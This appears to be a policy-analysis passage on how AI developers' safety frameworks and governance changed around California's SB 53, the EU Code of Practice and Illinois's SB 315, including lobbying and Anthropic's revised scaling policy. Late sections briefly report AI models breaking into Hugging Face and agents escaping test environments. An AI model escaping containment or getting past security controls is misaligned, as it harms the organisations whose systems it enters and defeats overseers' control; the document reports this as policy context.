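The table shows this method applied to ten documents from five developers. The Future of Life Institute lists the versions in use in 2025, and the other dates come from the companies. A minus sign means days before the legal date.

| Document | Date | From SB 53's signature | From SB 53's application | From the start of EU duties | From the start of EU enforcement |
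|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | 15 April 2025 | −167 | −261 | −109 | −474 |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | −138 | −232 | −80 | −445 |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework 1.1 | 14 July 2025 | −77 | −171 | −19 | −384 |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | 20 August 2025 | −40 | −134 | +18 | −347 |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | −7 | −101 | +51 | −314 |
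| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | 19 December 2025 | +81 | −13 | +139 | −226 |
| xAI, Frontier AI Framework | 30 December 2025 | +92 | −2 | +150 | −215 |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | +200 | +106 | +258 | −107 |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | +241 | +147 | +299 | −66 |
| xAI, Frontier AI Framework, new version | 30 June 2026 | +274 | +180 | +332 | −33 |

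Anthropic's and xAI's December documents are the clearest examples of changes made in anticipation of a law. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) opens with the date SB 53 would take effect. xAI (2025) stated that its framework complied with the law and copied the statutory definition of catastrophic risk into a footnote. Both companies used most of the 94 days they had before the law took effect.

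Unlike the Californian dates, the European dates help separate the effect of duties starting to apply from the effect of their becoming enforceable. OpenAI's May framework and xAI's June framework both use the Code's terms, and xAI (2026) cites the Code as the source of its risk categories. The two frameworks appeared about ten and eleven months after the duties began, but only 66 and 33 days before the AI Office could enforce them. This suggests that the prospect of penalties influenced their timing more than the start of the duties did. However, two documents are limited evidence, and Anthropic's framework, which also serves other regulatory requirements, appeared 226 days before European enforcement.

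The date of a policy change can also mislead readers about its cause. Meta updated its framework four days after the EU published the Code, but the update was probably not a response. Meta declined to sign the Code, as Kodama and Chen note, and four days is little time to rewrite a policy. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) appeared a week before the governor signed SB 53, but the Code is a more plausible influence on it than the Californian law. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that the framework covered harmful manipulation, a risk that is in the Code but not in SB 53.

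The April revision of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is harder to classify. The company describes it as a complement to Google's other responsibility and safety practices. Its 106-day lag would measure a response to SB 53 only if Google used the document to comply with that law.

Meta published its most recent change at least 60 days before European enforcement began, though the exact date is unclear. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026, already credits Meta with a framework that describes risks and threats in more detail.

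### OpenAI's 147 days

OpenAI published its compliance framework much later than Anthropic and xAI published theirs. It did so on 28 May 2026, 147 days after 1 January and 66 days before European enforcement began on 2 August.

When OpenAI published its governance framework, SB 53 had required large developers to publish one since January, and the European duties were almost ten months old. OpenAI was ahead only of European enforcement and the laws in New York and Illinois. The dates therefore don't support the claim in *OpenAI Published Its AI Governance Framework Before the Laws Required It*, by Tech Jack Solutions, that the publication was early.

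OpenAI already had a framework during the 147-day lag, the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, and a dispute in February 2026 suggests that this document served as its SB 53 framework in the meantime. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by departing from the Preparedness Framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was "confident" it complied with SB 53 and disputed the watchdog's reading of the Preparedness Framework.

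The Preparedness Framework was most likely OpenAI's SB 53 framework for those five months. If OpenAI had published a separate framework for California, its simplest defence would have been that the Preparedness Framework was not the legally binding text, and Nolan reports no such defence. This evidence is indirect, since OpenAI may have preferred to defend its conduct on the merits. If the Preparedness Framework did fill that role, the 147 days would be the time OpenAI took to write a dedicated legal document, and a regulator could still ask whether the older text covered all ten topics that the law lists.

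Reports also differ on when the Illinois House passed SB 315. Mondaq says it was the day the new framework came out, while Tech Jack Solutions says the unanimous vote was the day before. OpenAI dates its announcement 28 May, which puts the vote on 28 May by Mondaq's account and 27 May by Tech Jack Solutions'. The House's record of the vote would settle the date.

The order of events would be much the same with either date. OpenAI must have started work on a 20-page framework before the vote, and the governor signed the bill 39 days after OpenAI published it. OpenAI names only California's and the EU's laws in the framework, although Mondaq describes it as expressly designed to match the laws of California, New York and Illinois. OpenAI had endorsed the Illinois bill and may have timed the announcement to support it. That would explain the choice of day but not the months of delay before it.

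### When the structures appeared

The dates for governance structures are less precise. Some come from board decisions or changelogs, but others are only the day a company described a structure that may have existed earlier. The next table pairs each company's structures with the document in which it addressed the new laws, or with its latest framework where the link to a law is uncertain.

| Company | Structure | Earliest dated evidence | Document | Apparent order |
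|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer with wider duties | October 2024 | 19 December 2025 | Structure in place before the law |
| OpenAI | Safety committee that can halt releases | 15 September 2024 | 28 May 2026 | Structure in place before the law |
| OpenAI | Agreement that secures the committee's powers | October 2025 | 28 May 2026 | Structure first |
| OpenAI | Irish directors' oversight of systemic risk | 28 May 2026 | 28 May 2026 | Both together |
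| Google DeepMind | AGI Safety Council | Before 22 September 2025 | 17 April 2026 | Structure in place before the law |
| Meta | Leadership team that decides on releases | By 14 July 2025 | By 3 June 2026 | Structure in place before the law |
| xAI | Periodic audits by staff who own risks | 30 December 2025 | 30 December 2025 | Both together |
| xAI | Substantial safety team | None found by 3 June 2026 | 30 December 2025 | Document first |

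"Before the law" here means before the governor signed SB 53. The table classifies structures rather than companies because one company can follow several patterns. For example, OpenAI's safety committee had its powers a year before SB 53, but the first public evidence of the Irish directors' role is the May framework.

SB 53 codified some structures that companies already had. METR found that all 12 companies with published policies in December 2025 had included some form of accountability, such as internal or external oversight. The law mostly added a description of these structures, so it makes little sense to ask which change it caused first. Anthropic, for example, already had a risk officer, but an observer who overlooked the dates might credit SB 53 with creating the role.

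Only one entry clearly shows a legally driven structural change coming before the document, and that change came from charity law. The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated directly over who would control OpenAI and did not need a published safety policy to do so. OpenAI's compliance framework followed about seven months later. The type of legal power therefore seems to affect the order. Officials who can bargain over a company's structure may change it before any document appears, while a law that requires a document will more likely produce that first.

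xAI is the best candidate for a document that came before the structure. It published a framework for California in December and another in June that follows the Code. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute advised the company to build a substantial safety team and reported no evidence of a meaningful one, based on what it had collected by 3 June. It also found no procedure connecting a breach of xAI's thresholds to its decisions about releases. However, xAI was among the companies that did not answer the Institute's survey, so it may have had staff or procedures that the reviewers could not see.

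Google DeepMind's record is unusual in that the company dropped its councils' names in version 3.0 of its framework, then added a governance section in version 3.1. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, calls that section thin. The councils may have worked the same way throughout, in which case the company twice changed how it described its structure without changing the structure itself.

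### Why a duty to publish favours the document

Regulation probably changes developers' public safety policies before their internal governance, partly because outsiders can check the policies more easily. On the day SB 53 took effect, anyone could see whether a large developer had a framework on its website, but nobody outside the company could check whether a safety committee had met. A company that hasn't published a framework immediately risks a fine and bad publicity, while the lack of a committee may go unnoticed for years. A small group of lawyers and safety staff can also write a framework in a few weeks, but creating a new body with real authority requires the consent of the executives who would lose some of theirs.

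SB 53 sets no order, however. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework, and all four duties began on the same day. The law also bans false statements about compliance with the framework, so a company may need to do structural work before it can truthfully publish it.

In November 2025, a developer drafting its section on incidents might describe a team that investigates when a monitor raises an alarm. A lawyer might then ask who is on the team and who answers alarms on Sundays, and learn that researchers have been handling them informally. The company could appoint people and publish the description in December, so that the structure changes first. Or it could write that it "may" investigate, and publish without appointing anyone.

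The wording therefore gives a clue to whether the document or the practice came first. OpenAI writes in its framework that it "maintains" response teams. If that is true, the teams already exist. If a company promises to set up a team by a certain date, the document comes first. A sentence about what the company may do is compatible with any order. In its December framework, xAI wrote that if it learns of an imminent threat, it "may" take steps such as notifying the police or shutting down a system. It could have written that without preparing anyone to take those steps.

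Some duties, such as SB 53's incident reports and anonymous channel, also require a structure whether or not the company has described it. If OpenAI complied with both from January, it had people doing these jobs at least 147 days before it published its dedicated framework.

Preparation may start even earlier for Illinois. The audit duty there starts in 2028, but Mondaq advises developers to begin looking for qualified evaluators now and to design their incident response around the shortest of the three states' deadlines. A developer that follows this advice would reorganise for the audit long before publishing anything about it.

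### What the public record misses

Because outsiders learn of a new structure only when somebody discloses it, the public record tends to make structures look later than they are.

Outsiders can date a governance structure only from the day they learn of it, which may be later than the day it began. Their estimate of the gap between the structure and the company's published framework is therefore off by however long the structure went undisclosed. If the framework is the first disclosure, the two changes seem simultaneous. OpenAI's Irish directors might have begun their oversight in August 2025, when the European duties started, or on the day the company published its framework, and the public record would look the same either way.

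The two entries for changes that happened together are therefore the least reliable in the table. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of audits in xAI's framework of 20 August 2025, and the company described its audits on 30 December. The audits began during those 132 days if both texts were complete, but they could be older if the August text left them out.

The opposite error is also possible, because a company may describe a structure it has not put in place. In its June framework, xAI wrote that it maintained "internal governance structures and practices designed to meet the requirements of applicable laws". OpenAI had used the same words in its framework 33 days earlier. xAI may have borrowed them, or both companies may have used a common template. A sentence that fits two such different companies is poor evidence that either reorganised.

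Documents can also be confidential. OpenAI's public framework summarises a fuller Safety and Security Framework that the company wrote for the Code. OpenAI may have finished the full version months before the summary, so its policy for Europe may have changed earlier than the table indicates.

The companies hold better evidence. Dated board minutes, committee charters and appointment letters would replace d with s, and incident logs would show when a team first did its job. Under the Code, signatories must record their main risk decisions, keep the documentation for at least ten years and give it to the AI Office on request. The office could therefore work out the true order of the changes, but it would not have to publish its findings.

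Outsiders could also narrow the range of dates using job advertisements, which often show when a company was still trying to fill a post, and accounts from former employees, who can say when a committee began to meet. The Future of Life Institute already surveys companies about whistleblowing, internal use of models and safety teams. If it also asked when each practice began, the answers would be evidence of the order in which the practices began, at least for the companies that reply.

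### A comparison with the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers the handling of personal data, allows a comparison with far more organisations. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and it applied from 25 May 2018, so companies had two years to prepare, compared with 94 days for SB 53.

*We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (Degeling, Utz and colleagues, 2019) tracked whether 6,579 popular websites in the then 28 EU member states had privacy policies, and whether the text changed, between December 2017 and October 2018. By the day the GDPR began to apply, 84.5% of the sites had a policy. Of the sites that already had one, 72.6% updated it close to that date, and the pace of change then slowed. Like Anthropic and xAI, most organisations acted near the deadline rather than when the law was adopted.

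The evidence on structure is less exact. The GDPR requires public bodies, and companies whose main business involves monitoring people on a large scale, to appoint a data protection officer. The officer advises on compliance and reports to top management. About a year after the law began to apply, the International Association of Privacy Professionals estimated that 500,000 organisations in Europe had registered one. Germany had required many companies to have such officers since the 1970s, so some of these posts were much older than the GDPR.

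These findings do not establish which change came first, because Degeling and colleagues counted websites, the association counted organisations, and neither followed the same company through both changes. But the GDPR shows how a law can make one change depend on the other. It requires a privacy notice to include the contact details of the company's data protection officer, if it has one. A company that needed an officer therefore had to appoint one, and so change part of its internal structure, before it could publish a complete notice.

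The GDPR also requires organisations to publish the officer's contact details and send them to a regulator, which makes that appointment visible. SB 53 has no similar requirement. From January 2027, New York and Illinois will require developers to give the authorities three contacts. Those filings will provide a date for one small part of each developer's structure, but they won't show whether the people named have any say over a release.

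## How a developer's strategic goals shape its response

Developers have responded differently to the same rules, and their goals may explain why. Anthropic signed the EU's Code of Practice and endorsed SB 53. Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed one of its three chapters. OpenAI opposed a California safety bill in 2024 but asked the state for a stronger safety law in 2026.

### Evidence of a developer's goal

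An observer can avoid circular reasoning by using only evidence that predates the response. For example, Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. To explain that decision, the observer would look at how Meta had made its money, released its models and dealt with European rules before that date. The table lists six kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it may reveal | Examples | Weakness |
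|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form and charter | Whether directors may put a mission ahead of profit | Anthropic is a public benefit corporation; a nonprofit controls OpenAI; Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, are ordinary listed companies | It permits such a choice but rarely forces one |
| Revenue mix | Which customers the company cannot afford to lose | Anthropic sells mainly to businesses; Meta and Alphabet earn most of their money from advertising | Business customers may want safety too |
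| Dependence on the EU | What it would cost to leave or delay | Europe provides over a fifth of Meta's revenue | The figure covers the whole company, not its AI models |
| Government contracts | How much official favour is worth | In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each | Governments want different things |
| Open-weight releases | How much control the company gives up to spread its models | Meta published the weights of its Llama models | Openness can serve a mission or undercut rivals |
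| Plans to go public | Pressure from future shareholders | Anthropic has confidentially submitted a draft registration statement | The filing came after its main choices on the Code and SB 53 |

Choices that require a company to give something up are better evidence of its goals than its charter. In 2024 Meta kept its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU and blamed the regulatory environment. It accepted a smaller audience to avoid the legal risk. xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation the same year, according to CNBC. OpenAI's December 2024 plan to remove its business from the nonprofit's control suggests that its managers cared more about raising capital than keeping the original structure.

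Anthropic most clearly put some of its principles ahead of a government customer in February 2026, when it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. But Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause development that month, so its mission did not always come first. Because of the cut-off rule, the refusal can help explain Anthropic's support for the Illinois law in May 2026 but not its endorsement of SB 53 the year before.

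On this evidence, Meta and Google probably put revenue first, and Anthropic probably gives its mission more weight than they give theirs. OpenAI and xAI are harder to classify. Legal form alone predicts little, since both Anthropic and OpenAI had a legally stated mission in September 2025 but only Anthropic endorsed SB 53.

A developer's standing with government is the hardest goal to measure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the Trump administration moved American AI policy towards deregulation while California and the EU were adding rules. A company that wanted favour in Washington might therefore have resisted the California and EU rules, but all four companies with the new Pentagon contracts signed at least part of the Code within weeks of the award. Either the contracts mattered little to their decision to sign, or the companies did not expect Washington to punish them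 for it.

### Oliver's five responses

In *Strategic Responses to Institutional Processes* (1991), the management scholar Christine Oliver classified organisations' responses to outside pressure, from passive conformity to active resistance, and gave three tactics for each. Earlier theorists had mostly explained why organisations conform, and Oliver wanted to explain why some resist. The last column of the table applies her scheme to AI developers.

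| Response | Oliver's tactics | Developers' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiesce | Follow habit, imitate others, comply | Anthropic and OpenAI sign the whole Code |
| Compromise | Balance demands, meet some of them, bargain | xAI signs one chapter; OpenAI asks California to accept the Code in place of state rules |
| Avoid | Conceal non-compliance, limit inspection, leave | Meta keeps some models out of the EU |
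| Defy | Ignore, challenge, attack | Meta publicly refuses to sign the Code |
| Manipulate | Co-opt critics, influence the rules, control the people who make them | Companies lobby on bills; companies and executives fund election campaigns |

Oliver uses "manipulate" for any attempt to change a demand or the people who make it, so the term includes ordinary lobbying. Similarly, "defy" can describe a lawful refusal. Meta broke no law by declining the Code, which is voluntary.

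Oliver expected organisations to resist a demand less when it fits their goals, when they depend on whoever makes it and when it is legally enforceable. She expected them to resist more when different authorities make conflicting demands or when a demand takes away freedom they value. Both her account and the theory of party change include goals, but her other conditions can explain why two companies with the same goal respond differently.

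Her scale has no good category for a company that asks for more regulation. Such a company is active but is not resisting, and the nearest category is manipulation. It is clearer to ask separately whether a company accepts a rule and whether it tries to shape it. In Illinois, Anthropic did both. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that amendments to SB 315 addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the safety group Secure AI and the state's emergency agency. The amendments clarified auditors' qualifications, the content of the audit and the protection of confidential information.

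### Choices about the Code

Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that the AI Act bound developers whether or not they signed the Code, but that signatories could expect more legal certainty.

**Anthropic.** When it announced that it would sign, Anthropic praised the Code's flexibility and said that it advanced transparency, safety and accountability, and that the frameworks it requires build on the Responsible Scaling Policy. These reasons fit a company that puts its mission first, but a commercial company in the same position could have made the same choice. Anthropic already did much of what the Code requires, so signing required less new work than it would have for a company without a similar policy, and European business customers may have welcomed the signature.

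Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. He added that it would hold back the development of frontier models in Europe and hurt the European businesses that build on them. This suggests that Meta put its freedom to release products ahead of good relations with the EU, as it had in 2024.

Copyright may also explain Meta's refusal to sign. Music Business Worldwide's *Meta rejects EU’s AI Code of Practice* notes that the Code restricts how companies collect copyrighted material, and authors had sued Meta over the books it used to train Llama. But copyright cannot be the whole reason, because xAI objected to the same provisions and still signed the safety chapter. Meta's open-weight models may explain part of the difference. Once a company has published a model's weights, it cannot recall them or watch everyone who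 uses them, which makes promises about monitoring and incidents harder to keep.

**xAI.** xAI said in a July 2025 post on X that it supported AI safety and would sign the safety and security chapter. It called the rest harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions an overreach. Its founder, Elon Musk, has long warned about dangerous AI and publicly backed SB 1047 in 2024, so safety may have been a real motive. The company may also have accepted the chapter it expected to affect its business least. This second explanation is at least as likely, given the weak plans for treating risk in xAI's August 2025 framework and the lack of evidence that it has a substantial safety team.

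**Google** agreed to sign the EU AI Code of Practice, but with reservations. Kent Walker, Alphabet's president of global affairs, said the final Code came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals, but he feared departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets (Euronews, 2025). His reasons were almost entirely commercial, which fits a company that puts revenue first. The press report *Google confirms it will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* suggests that Google also wanted to influence how officials applied the Code. The two explanations are compatible, since a company that fears losing trade secrets has good reason to stay close to the officials who will ask for them.

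**OpenAI** saw the Code as a workable way to meet European rules and grow in the region, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Its reasons were closer to Google's than to Anthropic's.

Google and Meta are both listed American companies that make most of their money from advertising, earn a large share of their revenue in Europe and disliked parts of the Code, yet only Google signed it. The label "revenue first" is therefore too broad to predict whether a company would sign. Google sells cloud services and access to its models to European businesses, which value legal certainty. Meta gave its models away, so it had fewer customers to reassure.

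### OpenAI on state law, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI has taken positions on several state bills. Press reports sometimes confuse SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, with SB 53, the narrower bill he signed a year later. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047. In *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a letter dated 21 August, its chief strategy officer Jason Kwon supported the aim of safe development but said that the federal government should regulate frontier models. He wrote that biological and nuclear threats were matters of national security and that federal agencies had the expertise to handle them. He also warned that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California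 AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Wiener was nearly right, because Kwon mentioned the safety protocols and the proposed state board mainly to argue that a state was the wrong authority to oversee them.

OpenAI's position on SB 53 before it passed was less direct. On 11 August 2025, Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wrote to Newsom on the company's behalf without naming the bill (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). He asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed the EU's Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for security risks. He also wanted the state to exempt small developers.

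This proposal would have removed much of what SB 53 added. A developer could have relied on a voluntary testing agreement with CAISI instead of publishing a safety framework. The Code would have been a closer substitute, though it requires developers to publish less. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a critique of the letter, calls the proposal regulatory arbitrage, which means choosing the least demanding rules. The term fits the CAISI option well but is less fair to the Code, because OpenAI (2025) had a reasonable argument that a company should not have to prove the same thing twice.

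A month later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) listed Anthropic among the bill's registered supporters and did not list OpenAI, Google or Meta on either side. The committee warned that some groups might not have updated their positions after recent amendments, and a company can lobby without registering a position. Still, the record shows OpenAI looking for a substitute but does not show it formally opposing the bill.

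Later press accounts describe OpenAI's position on SB 53 less carefully. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* says that OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2024, but the bill that year was SB 1047. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, also writes that the company opposed SB 53. It would be more accurate to say that OpenAI tried to get around SB 53.

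In 2026 OpenAI began to promote similar state laws. Lehane told Politico that the company wanted several big states to mirror each other and so create a national standard in practice, a plan he called "reverse federalism". Illinois suited the plan. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that lawmakers there estimated that Illinois, California and New York together had about 40% of the American AI market.

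OpenAI first supported a different Illinois bill, SB 3444. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), the bill would have protected a developer from lawsuits over catastrophic harm if the developer had published its safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. Lehane later called the company's blanket support an oversight and said OpenAI had never supported the liability shield, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. His account is hard to accept in full because limiting liability was the bill's main purpose.

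By May, OpenAI and Anthropic were testifying in favor of SB 315. Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the effort to create a national standard. CBS News reports that the House passed the bill 110–0 on a Wednesday, which would be 27 May, the day before OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework.

OpenAI's support included the yearly outside audit, which California had dropped, and the company praised it in the Daily Herald as a more rigorous form of accountability. The concession was limited because, as *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out, the auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own standards.

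OpenAI's view of what states should do had changed less than its view of particular bills. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) wrote that states should not manage national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews. Kwon had made the same argument in 2024. Lehane also warned that extra provisions could produce "policy creep" and a patchwork of laws. In both years OpenAI wanted one predictable national standard. It opposed a state law when it hoped Congress would act, then promoted nearly identical state laws after Congress had not.

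OpenAI's request of August 2026 fits this pattern less well. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or testing. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger security throughout development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls. If only California made these changes, its law would differ more from those of New York and Illinois, and Lehane had warned against such differences in July. OpenAI may have expected other states to copy the amendment, wanted to repair its reputation, or learned that the law had a gap. The public evidence does not show which of these motives applied. The amendment would also have required OpenAI's rivals to do the same monitoring.

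When Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill, it named three changes it wanted: better ways to decide which models to cover, more detail about tests and safeguards, and a power for regulators to update the rules. OpenAI asked for changes to the law later, though Constantin calls it the first major AI laboratory to do so. By September 2026, according to Forkast, OpenAI was supporting further measures in California and asking Congress for mandatory national rules.

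### Political spending

Spending on elections can be better evidence of what a company or its leaders want than endorsing a bill, which takes little effort. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million. It opposes candidates who favour what it regards as excessive AI regulation. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who had sponsored the RAISE Act.

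OpenAI now praises New York's law, but Brockman's donations suggest that its leadership was less united in favour of state regulation than Lehane's articles imply. He gave his own money, so the donations do not establish the company's policy. Under the theory of party change, that policy would depend on which faction is dominant. If Brockman's view prevailed, OpenAI might support only the parts of state law that helped it avoid stricter rules.

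Meta has put tens of millions of dollars into its own political groups, which support state candidates who favour lighter rules for AI. This spending is consistent with its refusal to sign the Code. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election, mostly to support Donald Trump, but he also owned a rocket company and a carmaker with a great deal at stake, so his spending is weak evidence of xAI's goals.

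Google has been less visible. It registered no position on SB 53, but Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose partners include Google, opposed the bill. A company can contest a bill through a trade group without putting its own name to the objection, although a member does not necessarily agree with everything the group does.

Political spending has to be used carefully as evidence of a developer's goals, because much of it concerns the same laws as the responses it might explain. Meta's opposition to state rules in 2025 and its refusal to sign the Code may both result from one strategy, in which case neither explains the other. Donations are more useful for checking whether a company means what it says in public. Anthropic's and Meta's donations are consistent with their public positions, but it is uncertain whether OpenAI's are.

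### The charge of regulatory capture

Economists use "regulatory capture" for regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to control. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that established firms often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear to win state rules that damaged start-ups.

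Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, complained to Illinois legislators that SB 315's audit requirement was expensive for companies with few or no lawyers, Shaw Local reports.

The usual reply to the claim that large developers support these laws to burden start-ups is that the laws exempt small firms. The heavier duties in all three states, including the Illinois audit, apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which can afford lawyers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the distinction between large and small companies as a reason for supporting SB 53, telling KQED, "We don't want to stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition." OpenAI's 2025 letter also asked for an exemption for small firms, which a company trying to burden start-ups would be unlikely to do.

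California's legislators raised SB 53's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million before the final vote. Three trade groups then complained that the law covered too few companies. They argued that a small firm could build a dangerous model and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. They also cited the governor's expert group, which had advised against thresholds based on company size. Their criticism of the law as a safety measure is fair, but it contradicts the claim that the law was designed to crush small competitors.

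The exemption does not rule out every version of the charge. The fixed costs of compliance take the largest share of revenue from companies just above the threshold. A $2 million audit would take 0.4% of a company's revenue if it earned $500 million, but only 0.01% if it earned $20 billion. The law could also hurt large rivals that have done less safety work. Anthropic said it wanted a level playing field, on which competition would not push companies to weaken their safety practices. If Anthropic already paid for those practices and xAI did not, a law that made both pay would help Anthropic commercially and also reduce the danger it says it is worried about, so its support for the law is consistent with both motives.

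A more plausible form of capture is industry influence over the content of the rules. Before SB 53 passed, legislators dropped its audits, cut its maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from its whistleblower protections. The Assembly committee says they narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. Anthropic endorsed it three days after the last of these amendments. Companies that help write a law have obvious reasons to prefer one they already obey. But industry influence has not always weakened the laws. The Illinois amendments also addressed the concerns of Secure AI, which wanted audits, and Anthropic and OpenAI both accepted the resulting stricter law.

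### Goals, acceptance and the order of change

A developer's strategic goals only roughly predict how far it will accept a rule, and they are most predictive while the developer still has a choice. Meta's earlier conduct in Europe suggested that it would refuse to sign the Code, and Anthropic's existing policies suggested that it would support SB 53. But goals don't explain why Google signed the Code and Meta refused, because the two companies had similar goals. How much each depended on European business customers is a better explanation.

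Developers' responses differ less once a law applies. Meta rejected the Code but still updated its safety framework, and xAI copied SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk into its own framework. Oliver would expect this when a government can compel obedience. Differences in goals may then affect how specific the documents are and how much power safety staff have.

Strategic goals have been less useful for predicting when developers respond. Anthropic and xAI responded very differently to the Code, yet they published their documents for SB 53 within 11 days of each other. OpenAI published its own five months later. A developer that cares most about its standing with government should publish early, so the delay counts against explaining OpenAI's behaviour that way, unless OpenAI considered its older framework sufficient.

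A developer's strategic goals do little to predict whether its policy or its structure changes first. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all assigned responsibility for decisions about risk before SB 53 became law, whatever their goals. Anthropic's case fits the prediction that a mission-driven company will mostly codify what it already does. xAI may have published a framework before it built a substantial safety team, which would be the order predicted for a company that puts revenue first. However, xAI was also younger and had fewer safety practices to codify, which would explain the same order whatever its goals.

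The Illinois audits will provide a fairer test because none of the companies has had to comply yet and each can choose its own auditor. An observer could classify the companies' goals now, before the companies respond. If goals shape responses, a company that puts its mission first will hire an auditor well before 2028 and give its safety team enough authority to fix the problems the auditor finds. A company that puts revenue first will wait for the deadline, narrow its framework beforehand and choose the least demanding auditor.

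## Changes that competition and safety incidents caused

Competition and safety incidents, rather than new laws, seem to have caused some of the largest changes that AI developers made in 2026. In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause and gave competition as the main reason. After AI agents escaped from test environments in the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed their own work and promised outsiders more access. Companies might therefore have made some of the changes that followed SB 53 or the EU's Code even without them.

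### The pause commitment and its replacement

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from May 2025, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". If the safeguards were not ready in time, it was supposed to pause.

The promise always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces it through the policy's versions. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards whenever a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. But this exception was in a footnote, and many readers thought the commitment was binding.

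Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including those against novices making biological weapons. The old policy would also have required Anthropic, at a later threshold, to protect model weights from theft by the most capable states, but version 3.0 only recommends this for the industry.

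Anthropic added two kinds of public document, the Risk Report and the Frontier Safety Roadmap. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. If a decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets nonbinding goals for safety work, and Anthropic grades its own progress.

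Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both involving a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own measures match theirs. It also promises to make a significant effort to adopt any better safeguard that a rival has introduced at a similar cost, but it may not delay to do so. Anthropic's old policy had stricter default requirements, which it could relax if rivals were careless.

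### The argument from collective action

Anthropic's case for the change begins with the claim that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one careful company stops while the others continue, the least careful set the pace of development, and the company that stopped loses its influence over policy and its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic therefore argues that a pause by one developer could leave the world less safe.

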